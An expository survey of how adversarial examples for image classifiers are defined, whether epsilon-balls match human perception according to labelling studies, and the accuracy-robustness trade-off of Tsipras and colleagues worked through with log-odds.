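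As the radius grows, the constant-in-the-ball requirement increasingly favours a constant classifier. Suppose the balls around two inputs, x₁ and x₂, share a point z. A classifier with zero risk must give z both the label c(x₁) and the label c(x₂), so the two inputs must have the same true label. If overlapping balls link all the data, zero risk is possible only when every input has the same true label. At the largest radius, each ball is the whole input space. Any classifier that outputs more than one label then has a risk of 100%, and the best classifier always outputs the most common label. Under the exact-in-the-ball requirement, the best classifier at that radius is the true function.

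Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves that for any rule of the "all of these bits are 1" kind on random bits, always outputting 0 has a lower constant-in-the-ball risk than the true rule, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. For the ten-bit rule, the risk is 1/1024 for always outputting 0 and 11/1024 for the true rule. The gap is larger for parity rules, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true rule has a risk of 100%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier.

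Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact-in-the-ball requirement because they want an attack to succeed only when the classifier mislabels the perturbed input. In the thesis, Gourdeau makes the choice depend on the problem. Requiring a constant label suits classes with a clear gap between them, such as boats and dogs in CIFAR-10, while exactness is more relevant where many inputs lie close to a true boundary.

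### The case for the original label

An evaluator can check the corrupted-instance condition using only the classifier and the true label of x, which the dataset records. This is a large practical advantage over the error-region condition, which requires the true label of x′, a point that nobody has labelled. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, list all three conditions and choose the corrupted-instance one. They point out that the error-region condition is usually impossible to measure, and that a network could pass a prediction-change test by always giving the same wrong answer.

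Asking people for the missing labels would be slow and expensive. Mądry and colleagues' strongest attack on MNIST took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, which gives about 2,000 points per image, or 20 million for the 10,000 test images. Even if people labelled only one final image per test image, each new attack on each new classifier would need 10,000 more labels.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) presents the ball as a substitute for this labelling. Ideally, researchers would test a classifier on every possible input, but they can't label every input, so they extend each known label to the points around it. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class, so that the test covers more of the input space. Goodfellow calls it a "common misconception" that the aim is to keep perturbations too small to see. With labels extended this way,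 researchers can use the corrupted-instance condition to measure the error-region condition without collecting new labels, and the measurement is accurate as long as the true class stays the same throughout each ball. Goodfellow describes the result as a toy game for basic research rather than a model of real attacks.

The error-region condition also requires more of the training data. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every natural input are equal, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. No amount of natural training data can show which, because both rules label every natural input correctly. The rules disagree if an attacker flips one of the two bits, so whatever a classifier outputs for the changed input is wrong under one of them.

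They extend this argument to every class of rules except trivial ones, such as a choice between "always 0" and "always 1". If the learner sees only random labelled examples and nothing is known about the input distribution, no algorithm can guarantee a low error-region risk from a reasonable amount of data, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. Gourdeau contrasts this with a 2019 proof by Montasser and colleagues that guarantees for any distribution are possible under the corrupted-instance condition.

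The input x′ may also have no true label. In some datasets the same input can occur with different labels, so no function c exists. Diochnos and colleagues also mention images designed to fool people with limited time, which are so confusing that "I do not know" would be a plausible answer. The error-region condition needs a rule for such cases, but the corrupted-instance condition doesn't, because an evaluator can still compare h(x′) with the label recorded for x.

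Diochnos and colleagues accept that any of the three conditions might serve as an approximation when the truth at x′ is unavailable, but they object to making the approximation the definition. An evaluator who treats the corrupted-instance risk as an estimate has a reason to check whether true labels change inside the ball, which for images requires evidence from human viewers. That reason disappears if the risk is the definition, because a change in the true label then can't affect the result.

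### Inputs that are wrong from the start

An input that the classifier already gets wrong needs no perturbation under the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions, because x′ = x satisfies both. The prediction-change condition still requires the predicted label to change. In the two-feature example, g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the point (0, 0) has a score of −5 and gets the label −1. If its true label is +1, its minimum ℓ∞ distance is 0 under the corrupted-instance condition and 5/7 ≈ 0.71 under the prediction-change condition, where the "successful attack" corrects the classifier's mistake.

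Some definitions, including those of Mu and Lim and of Petersen and Zech, avoid this by requiring the original prediction to be correct. How much the choice matters depends on the classifier's standard accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 inputs right, and an attacker can stay within the budget and change its prediction on 30 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20 without changing any true label.

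| What the evaluator counts | Inputs | Share of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of prediction | 30 + 15 | 45% |
| Any wrong prediction in the ball | 30 + 20 | 50% |
| Only right predictions that become wrong | 30 | 30% |

All three figures describe the same attack on the same classifier.

Mu and Lim raise a puzzle about their own definition. If the classifier gets x wrong but a nearby point x′ right, then x looks like an adversarial example for x′, although nobody designed it. They keep the definition and deal with the problem in the measures built on it. Under adversarial accuracy, x fails because the original prediction is wrong. The attack failure rate, as they define it, doesn't require the original prediction to be correct, so x can pass if the attack happens to return only points that the classifier gets right. x can also pass under probabilistic robustness, which depends on the share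 of the ball that is wrongly labelled and gives no special weight to the centre.

### A definition without distance or success

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while working on the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, later preferred to use it much more broadly, for any input that an attacker deliberately designs to make a model err. This definition appeared in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post that Goodfellow co-wrote, and Gilmer and colleagues adopted it.

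The attacker doesn't have to start from an existing input or keep the change small. Goodfellow's example is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, taken to fool a vision model, which tagged it only as "material". Under this definition, the same picture would not be an adversarial example if the photographer had just wanted a picture of an apple.

Goodfellow's definition also doesn't require the attack to succeed. If attackers design 1,000 inputs and the model gets 300 of them wrong, its error rate on adversarial examples is 30%. If only successful attempts counted, the error rate would be 100% by definition.

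Goodfellow measures mistakes against an absolute standard of correct behaviour, so this definition is closest to the error-region condition. For pictures, human labels may be the best available approximation to that standard, but people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. Goodfellow hopes for systems that are harder to fool than people.

Without a distance limit, the error-region risk is 100% for every classifier that makes even one mistake, because the attacker can submit that one input every time. Worst-case risk then can't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. The error rate on a collection of attacks still can, but it depends on the attackers' skill, so a low rate may only mean that the attacks were weak. With a distance limit, worst-case risk in principle doesn't depend on the attackers' skill.

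*SoK* (2024), which presents a framework for studying what attackers know, takes a position in between. Its definition compares the prediction with the changed input's own true label and sets no distance limit, but it requires the input to cause an error. It calls adversarial examples that start from a benign input "grounded".

### Choices since 2024

Researchers still haven't settled on one condition. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a "plethora of definitions" and looks for one that doesn't depend on human vision. That requirement makes the error-region condition hard to use for images, because the true label at x′ usually comes from human judgement.

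Work on attacks and leaderboards mostly uses the corrupted-instance condition, which counts a perturbed input as adversarial if the prediction differs from the original input's true label. Jung and Szyller and *SDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating robustness, both state this condition together with an ℓp budget.

The prediction-change condition is common in formal verification, where a program tries to prove that a classifier's output stays the same throughout a region. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses it to show that, whatever the budget, a classifier with continuous features can be robust at every point only if it gives every input the same label. If it gives more than one label, the label has to change somewhere, as it does when the image is brightened in small steps from black to white. In the two-feature example, the point (1, 0.51) has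 a score of 0.04, and lowering x₂ by 0.02 changes the label.

The result covers every point in the input space, including points that never occur in the data, and it depends on the success condition. If the true label changes along the same line as the prediction, the classifier is right on both sides of that line, so it is robust at every point under the error-region condition.

Petersen and Zech include both assumptions in their definition. The original prediction must be correct, and x and x′ must belong to the same relevant class, so the three conditions always agree. This definition excludes images that have become meaningless, as well as a 3 that has become a 7. Checking it requires the true label of x′, which the corrupted-instance condition doesn't need.

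Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, start with the prediction-change condition. They consider all three conditions nearly equivalent in practice, because accurate classifiers usually label the original input correctly and small perturbations rarely change the true label. But the distinction matters for theorems that prove adversarial examples must exist.

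Diochnos and colleagues' own theorem uses the error-region condition. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs made of n uniformly random bits, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits of each input can raise the error rate to 50%. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips. The proof shows that half of all inputs are close to an input that the classifier already gets wrong, so it doesn't apply to a perfect classifier. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues applies to perfect classifiers too, if no class is too concentrated in one part of the input space, but it uses the prediction-change condition. If a classifier is correct everywhere, every adversarial example that this theorem guarantees is an input whose true label has changed.

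A single paper may use two conditions. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) define an adversarial perturbation as one that leaves the true label unchanged and makes the classifier wrong about x + δ. If the classifier already gets an input wrong, the zero perturbation therefore counts as adversarial. For robust accuracy, they require the prediction to match the original's true label throughout the allowed region, and they note that this measures stability rather than correctness. In the example of the ten-bit rule with five flips allowed, no input has an adversarial perturbation under the first definition, but the same classifier's robust accuracy is 38% under the second.

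## Whether the epsilon-ball matches what people see as the same input

Using an epsilon-ball for images assumes that every point in the ball keeps the true label of the image at its centre, and that the changes worth defending against lie inside the ball. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) ask whether a small distance is sufficient for two images to look alike, and whether it is necessary. If it isn't sufficient, an evaluator may count a classifier's answer as an error even though people would give the same answer. A classifier with high adversarial accuracy can still fail on changes that leave a picture looking the same if a small distance isn't necessary.

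Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, write the claim about labels as a margin condition. With c(x) for the true label of x, it is

Pr[some x′ within ε of x has c(x′) ≠ c(x)] = 0.

In their version, c is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error when the data distribution is fully known. They suggest that human judgement serves as c for pictures. The condition covers every point in every ball, and almost none of those points are in any dataset.

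### Classes that lie close together

Sometimes the labelled data alone can show that ε is too large. Suppose (3, 1) has the true label +1 and (1.5, −0.5) has the true label −1. Their ℓ∞ distance is 1.5. With ε = 1, their ε-balls both contain the midpoint (2.25, 0.25). No classifier can be robust at both inputs, because it would have to give the midpoint both labels. With ε = 1.5, each input lies in the other's ε-ball, so a classifier that is robust at (3, 1) must give (1.5, −0.5) the label +1, which is an error on an unmodified input.

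The same holds for any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. If two inputs of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, no classifier is robust at both. If they lie within ε of each other, a classifier that is robust at one misclassifies the other.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked four image datasets for such pairs. For each image they found the nearest training image of another class under ℓ∞. These are the smallest distances, next to the budgets they considered typical:

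| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε, though for SVHN only after removing three of the 73,257 training images, two of which are copies of one picture with different labels. Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, has a few similar cases.

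Some MNIST research uses budgets larger than 0.1. At the 0.3 used by Mądry and colleagues, 2ε is 0.6, and the digits are still far enough apart. At 0.4, 2ε is 0.8, so the balls around at least one pair of training digits overlap.

A gap of more than 2ε between classes is also enough for a robust classifier to exist. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest image the data distribution can produce. An image moved by at most ε is still within ε of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than 2ε − ε = ε from every other class, so its label stays the same.

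That classifier labels the points between images by distance alone, and people may see those points differently. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets, and that some pictures of dogs may look like cats. More data of the same kind might not help. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and reduced to black and white. Even infinitely many such digits might not include a 3 with a faint extra stroke, but the ball around a 3 does include one.

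Distances between real digits also show that some norms match labels better than others. Goodfellow looked for the closest MNIST digits with different labels, leaving out 1s because many of them look like 7s. Under ℓ0 the closest pair was a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 pixels, with distances of 4.86 under ℓ2 and 1 under ℓ∞. Random noise that changes all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 leaves it readable, yet the noisy digit is farther from the original than the 3 is from the 7 under ℓ0 (784 pixels) and ℓ2 (7), and closer only under ℓ∞ (0.25). Goodfellow adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other examples. Under ℓ1 the closest pair, a 7 and a 9, was 19.9 apart, hardly more than the limit of 19.6 that Biggio and colleagues set for their attacker.

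### How people label images at the same distance

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 pictures, choosing from ten classes. Some participants saw original images. Others saw ordinary adversarial examples, which fooled a robust network by Mądry and colleagues but were not designed to mislead people. The rest saw images that the researchers had designed to mislead both the network and people, at a similar distance from the originals.

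For MNIST, a member of the team made the misleading images by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average, or about 35. For CIFAR-10, the ordinary and the misleading images came from nearly the same attack. It used SSIM, a standard index of how similar two images look, to steer towards the original in one case and away from it in the other. The table gives the participants' average accuracy:

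| Images and distance | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Images at about the same distance can therefore keep or lose their label, depending on which pixels change and how. But the CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about current benchmarks because the distances are large. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual budget of 0.5, and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose the 6 themselves because they found no established limit, and they accept that fooling people may be impossible with smaller budgets.

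### Digits that change while the classifier's answer stays the same

The misleading images fooled the network as well as people. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a small change that gives an image a new true label while the classifier keeps its old answer. They call the result an invariance-based adversarial example, because the classifier is invariant to a change it should respond to. It is a successful attack only under the error-region condition.

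One of their examples is a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. Changing a black or white pixel by 0.4 has no effect, since 0.4 rounds to 0 and 0.6 rounds to 1. This makes the classifier very robust under ℓ∞. But an attacker can use a grey of 0.4 to add the strokes that turn a 1 into a 4, and the rounding will erase them, so the classifier will give the image the same label as before.

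To find such images without a classifier, Jacobsen and colleagues compared a test digit with slightly rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes. Under ℓ∞, they moved each pixel as far towards its value in a close match as the limit allowed. Under ℓ0, they copied only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter. The median was 25 pixels, well below the 63 that differed between the closest real digits in Goodfellow's search.

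In their 2020 paper, Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people each label 100 digits, half of them unmodified. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. They reported that the ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55% of images, and the ℓ∞ attack on 21% with ε = 0.3 and 37% with ε = 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits, which raised the ℓ∞ success rates to 26% with ε = 0.3 and 88% with ε = 0.4.

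The 2019 paper repeats the 55% and 21% in a table, but its text gives 48 and 14 successes out of 100. The lower figures probably reflect the 70% threshold, since 48 changed, 34 unchanged and 18 undecided images add up to 100. Even so, people saw a different digit in a substantial share of the images.

A proof of robustness does not protect a network against changes within the ε-ball that alter the label people would give. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, but its labels matched the human labels on only 63%. On the hand-edited digits, they matched 12% of the time. The proof correctly guarantees that the network's label stays fixed in most of the balls, but people think the label of these digits should change.

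Adversarial training seems to make this failure more common. Of the 37 digits that the automatic attack changed at ε = 0.4, an ordinary network gave the new human label to 51%, while a defence with a reported adversarial accuracy of 60% at the same ε did so for 8%. The evidence is weaker at ε = 0.3, where the ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of only 21 digits and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained for that ε agreed on none. In the 2019 paper, the ordinary network's figure was also 0%.

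Tramèr and colleagues then trained networks with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the budget rose, and even networks with budgets under 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. They attribute this to regularities in MNIST that survive large perturbations but have little to do with how people read digits. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, although people still read a thinly drawn 8 as an 8. Also training the networks on rotated and shifted digits raised their agreement with people, but not to the ordinary network's level.

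*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) also looks for changes that leave a classifier's label fixed, but large ones instead of small ones. It notes that nobody has yet measured how people respond to the resulting images, and that robustness to small changes may or may not carry over to large ones.

### CIFAR-10 at the usual budget

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is roughly ten times the 8/255 that is standard for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people at the smaller budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals.

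On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which puts human accuracy on the whole test set at 90.46%. The attack didn't cause all of the roughly 10% of errors, because the labellers also made mistakes on the original images. They did 25% worse on the attacked images, so their accuracy on the originals was about 85% if this means a quarter worse, or 89% if it means 25 percentage points.

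Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave it the original label. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network. The others showed no clear object. Removing all 727 raises the network's adversarial accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Three labellers from the research team are a small sample, and 32 × 32 photographs are hard to make out, so some of the 727 may be valid. But the number of balls that contain a change of label could also be higher, because AutoAttack searched for the network's errors, not for images that people would relabel, and the labellers didn't look at any of the 7,371 images on which AutoAttack failed.

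Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who found that attacked images mislead people more easily if the attacked network has had adversarial training. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives an informal example. Within the standard budget of 8/255, Fort changed a robust classifier's answer from house to road on one image and from sea to mountain on another. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly gave the same wrong answers. These two selected images show that attacks within this budget can mislead people, but not how often they do.

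### Noticing that an image has changed

People can notice that a picture has been altered and still recognise what it shows, so the visibility of the change has to be tested separately. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people judged whether bird photographs had been perturbed. They did poorly at the smallest budgets, but identified most of the altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. They had seen practice examples and saw several versions of the same photographs, which probably made the changes easier to spot.

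*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found much lower detection for an attack on models that take both images and text. People identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 grey levels and 27.4% at 8.

The same paper compares four attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 16. Ten people each looked at 40 altered images and had to pick the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. These figures show relative visibility rather than detection rates, because each person had to pick half the images. They suggest that perturbations with the same budget can differ widely in how visible they are.

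### Harmless changes outside the ball

In a picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. No change could be larger under any ℓp norm, but the picture still looks like the same stripes.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues fooled networks by slightly rotating and shifting images. Sharif and colleagues measured two of the resulting 32 × 32 images, a dog misclassified as a cat and a horse misclassified as a truck. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83 and the ℓ∞ distance at least 0.87, about 32 and 28 times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. Defences designed for ℓp balls failed against such changes. Other attacks bend an image locally, moving its pixels a short way instead of changing their brightness.

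Smooth changes in brightness and colour can also be large but hard to notice. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein used such changes, similar to soft shadows, in a 2020 attack on certified classifiers. The classifiers gave the altered images a wrong label and a certificate of robustness. This is possible because the certificate guarantees only that the classifier's label is constant within the ball around the altered image. In the two-feature example, g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the point (0, −1) has a score of −9 and a certified ℓ∞ radius of 9/7 ≈ 1.29 for the label −1. The certificate is valid even if the point's true label is +1.

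*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that no single, easily defined kind of perturbation is likely to cover what a deployed model will face. It also mentions fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects, which are hard even to describe mathematically.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robustness inside the ball also teaches a classifier to separate classes as people do elsewhere. They used four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255. With an image generator, they searched for pictures on which two of the classifiers favoured different classes, and kept 1,008. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements per picture. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while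 the classifiers matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

The design guarantees an average of 50%, because the two classifiers always disagree and exactly one of them matches the person's choice. It doesn't guarantee that the four classifiers will score alike, but none matched people much more often than the others. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to choose the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are deliberately difficult, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary photographs.

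### Distances designed to match perception

Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM, a possible replacement for ℓp norms as a measure of visual similarity, can give low scores to images that look alike and high scores to images that look different. SSIM is an obvious candidate because it agrees with human ratings of image quality, and it equals 1 for identical images. But the slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 against the original, while pictures of two different animals scored 0.89. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another person's face and only 0.87 against a noisy version of itself.

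Combining distances doesn't automatically help either. Requiring an image to be close to the original under both of two distances still excludes every harmless change that either distance excludes, while requiring closeness under at least one still admits every harmful change that either admits.

A learned perceptual distance compares the values that a trained network computes from two images, instead of their pixels. With φ(x) for a suitably scaled list of values from the network's inner layers, the distance is

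d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

In 2021, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed limiting the attacker by the distance between a neural network's internal activations for the original and altered images. Shifting an image slightly can change nearly every pixel but affect these activations much less, so a ball under this distance can include shifts and changes in shading as well as noise.

This assumes that φ changes a lot when people see a different object and only a little when they don't. Adversarial examples are evidence against that assumption. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had called them "particularly disappointing" because researchers were already using distances between network features to approximate perceptual distance. An attacker may also be able to find a picture that shows a different object but has almost the same φ as the original, which would put it inside the ball. Someone still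 has to choose the ball's radius, too.

Tramèr and colleagues prove a limit on all repairs of this kind. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify every image correctly by choosing the class of the nearest example. Constructing an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

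Without alignment, some image with the same label is at least as far from the original as an image with a different label. A radius large enough to include the harmless change then also includes the harmful one. A smaller radius can exclude the harmful change, but it leaves the harmless one untested. Even without alignment, all images within ε can have the same label if ε is small enough, and ℓ∞ can meet this condition for most images.

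### The ball as a minimal test

Defenders of the epsilon-ball can therefore give up the claim that it covers every change that matters. Suppose ε is so small that no point in any ball has a different true label from the centre. Every mistake inside a ball is then a real mistake, whatever else an attacker might do. The ball is also part of the larger set of all changes that preserve the true label, which gives

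accuracy over all label-preserving changes ≤ accuracy over the ball.

A classifier that fails inside the epsilon-ball can't be robust to every change that people ignore. Researchers can establish this without knowing what all those changes are, and any sound classifier should be robust inside the ball. Despite their criticism, Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness under ℓp norms a useful benchmark task.

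Current classifiers fail this test by a wide margin. Even without the 727 invalid images, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues mislabels 1,902 valid attacked images, which labellers still assigned to their original class. These make up 19% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so doubtful labels explain only part of the network's failures.

The argument holds only where labels stay the same inside the ball. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 they seem to for most images, but on MNIST at ε = 0.4 people gave a different label to 88% of the hand-edited digits. In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, training with larger budgets raised adversarial accuracy but lowered agreement with people on altered digits, so higher adversarial accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier.

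Modern Descartes' blog essay *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* compares research on norm-bounded attacks to a search for a lost key under a streetlight. In the comparison, researchers have thoroughly proved that the key isn't under the light, but anyone who looks just outside it finds the key. The essay adds that most defences increase errors on ordinary inputs, which helps an attacker who tries unmodified inputs until the model misclassifies one.

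Gilmer and colleagues object that few real attackers are confined to an epsilon-ball. A defence that works perfectly inside the ball may do nothing to stop the boxing-match pirate in their example. Someone who treats the ball as a minimal test of the classifier can accept this objection, since the test isn't meant to represent any particular attacker. But they then can't cite a high score as evidence that a system is secure.

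A limit on visible change is most realistic when a person inspects the inputs. Sharif and colleagues mention a disguised traveller at an airport, whom staff can stop if they notice the disguise. The budget should then depend on what an inspector would notice, and a budget that only preserves the true label may be too large. Most people in the bird survey could tell that a photograph had been altered when the budget was 8/255. For data other than images, there may be no human observer to model, and *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes the ℓp limit for such data as a somewhat arbitrary restriction on the attacker.

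## The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unmodified inputs. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues offered an explanation by constructing a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust within an ℓ∞ ball. Their theorem is correct, but its significance depends on the true label of the attacked inputs.

### A task in which no classifier has both

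In their data model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every input has d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} each follow N(ηy, 1), independently

Here N(m, 1) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. The feature x₁ is strong, for instance with p = 0.95, while the others are weak. With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

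An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can reverse the sign of this average's mean. If the label is +1, the attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that relies on the average is then right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so no budget below 1 can reverse its sign.

The theorem covers every classifier, not just averages. For p of at least 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η,

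standard accuracy ≥ 1 − δ implies adversarial accuracy ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature and leaves x₁ unchanged. The weak features then have the distribution they would have in the other class. An attacked input whose strong feature is right therefore has the same distribution as an unmodified input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. If the classifier gives the attacked input its original label, it would mislabel an identical unmodified input from the other class.

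Let e_r be the classifier's error rate on unmodified inputs whose strong feature is right, and e_w its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then

standard error = p·e_r + (1 − p)·e_w ≤ δ

accuracy under attack = p·e_w + (1 − p)·e_r.

Multiplying the first line by p/(1 − p) gives p·e_w + (p²/(1 − p))·e_r ≤ pδ/(1 − p). Since p is at least 0.5, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the left side is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. The accuracy under attack is therefore at most pδ/(1 − p), as claimed.

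Among 1,000 inputs with p = 0.95, the strong feature is wrong for 50. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes at most 10 errors, so it must classify at least 40 of those 50 correctly by relying on the weak features instead. Under attack, the 950 inputs with a correct strong feature look like those 50, and the classifier again relies on the weak features. It keeps the original label for at most a fifth of them, or 190 inputs, so its adversarial accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% standard accuracy, the bound is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% adversarial accuracy, the most the bound allows at that standard accuracy.

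*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers, but the proof assumes nothing about the classifier's form. It also assumes nothing about the amount of training data, so more data can't remove the trade-off.

Tsipras and colleagues prove separately that the training method matters. When the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975, an ordinary linear SVM has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% adversarial accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, because the attacker can more than cancel each one's contribution, and the resulting classifier's standard and adversarial accuracy are both p.

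### What the attack does to the true label

The attack moves the weak features to the other class's distribution, so it may also change the label that the evidence supports. This is easy to check with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a class, because the contributions from independent pieces of evidence can be added together.

A weak feature with value xᵢ contributes 2ηxᵢ to the log-odds of the label +1. When the true label is +1 and η = 3/√d, the d weak features together contribute 2dη² = 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 toward whichever class it indicates.

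| Input with true label +1 and a right strong feature | Weak features | Strong feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | +18 | +2.9 | +20.9 |
| After the attack | −18 | +2.9 | −15.1 |

After a typical attack, the odds are about 3.5 million to one in favour of the other class. The weak features vary randomly, but the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the more probable class, still gives more than 99% of the attacked inputs the opposite label. On a typical input, a perturbation of about 1.16η is enough to flip the label, well below the 2η in the theorem.

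If the Bayes-optimal label is the true one, most of these attacks change the true label, and a classifier is right to change its answer when they do. The attacks succeed under the corrupted-instance condition but mostly fail under the error-region condition. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayes-optimal classifier isn't robust in their example and that they implicitly assumed no classifier could be both robust and very accurate. They regard this as a property of the data.

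### Counting only changes that a reference classifier ignores

Suggala and colleagues object to a definition that penalises a classifier for following the truth. Their own definition uses a reference classifier g, such as human vision. A perturbation δ within the budget is adversarial for a classifier f only if

f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x) and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

For a perturbation to count as adversarial, the classifier must agree with the reference on the original input, the reference must give the original and perturbed inputs the same label, and the classifier must disagree with the reference on the perturbed input. Adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such a perturbation exists.

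Training then minimises standard risk + λ × adversarial risk, where λ is the weight on robustness. Suggala and colleagues prove that if the reference is Bayes-optimal, every classifier that minimises this sum is also Bayes-optimal, for any λ. For the plain error count, this holds because the reference itself has the lowest possible standard risk and zero adversarial risk, so no other classifier can do better on either term. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal classifier therefore keeps its standard accuracy of about 99.9% and has no adversarial risk.

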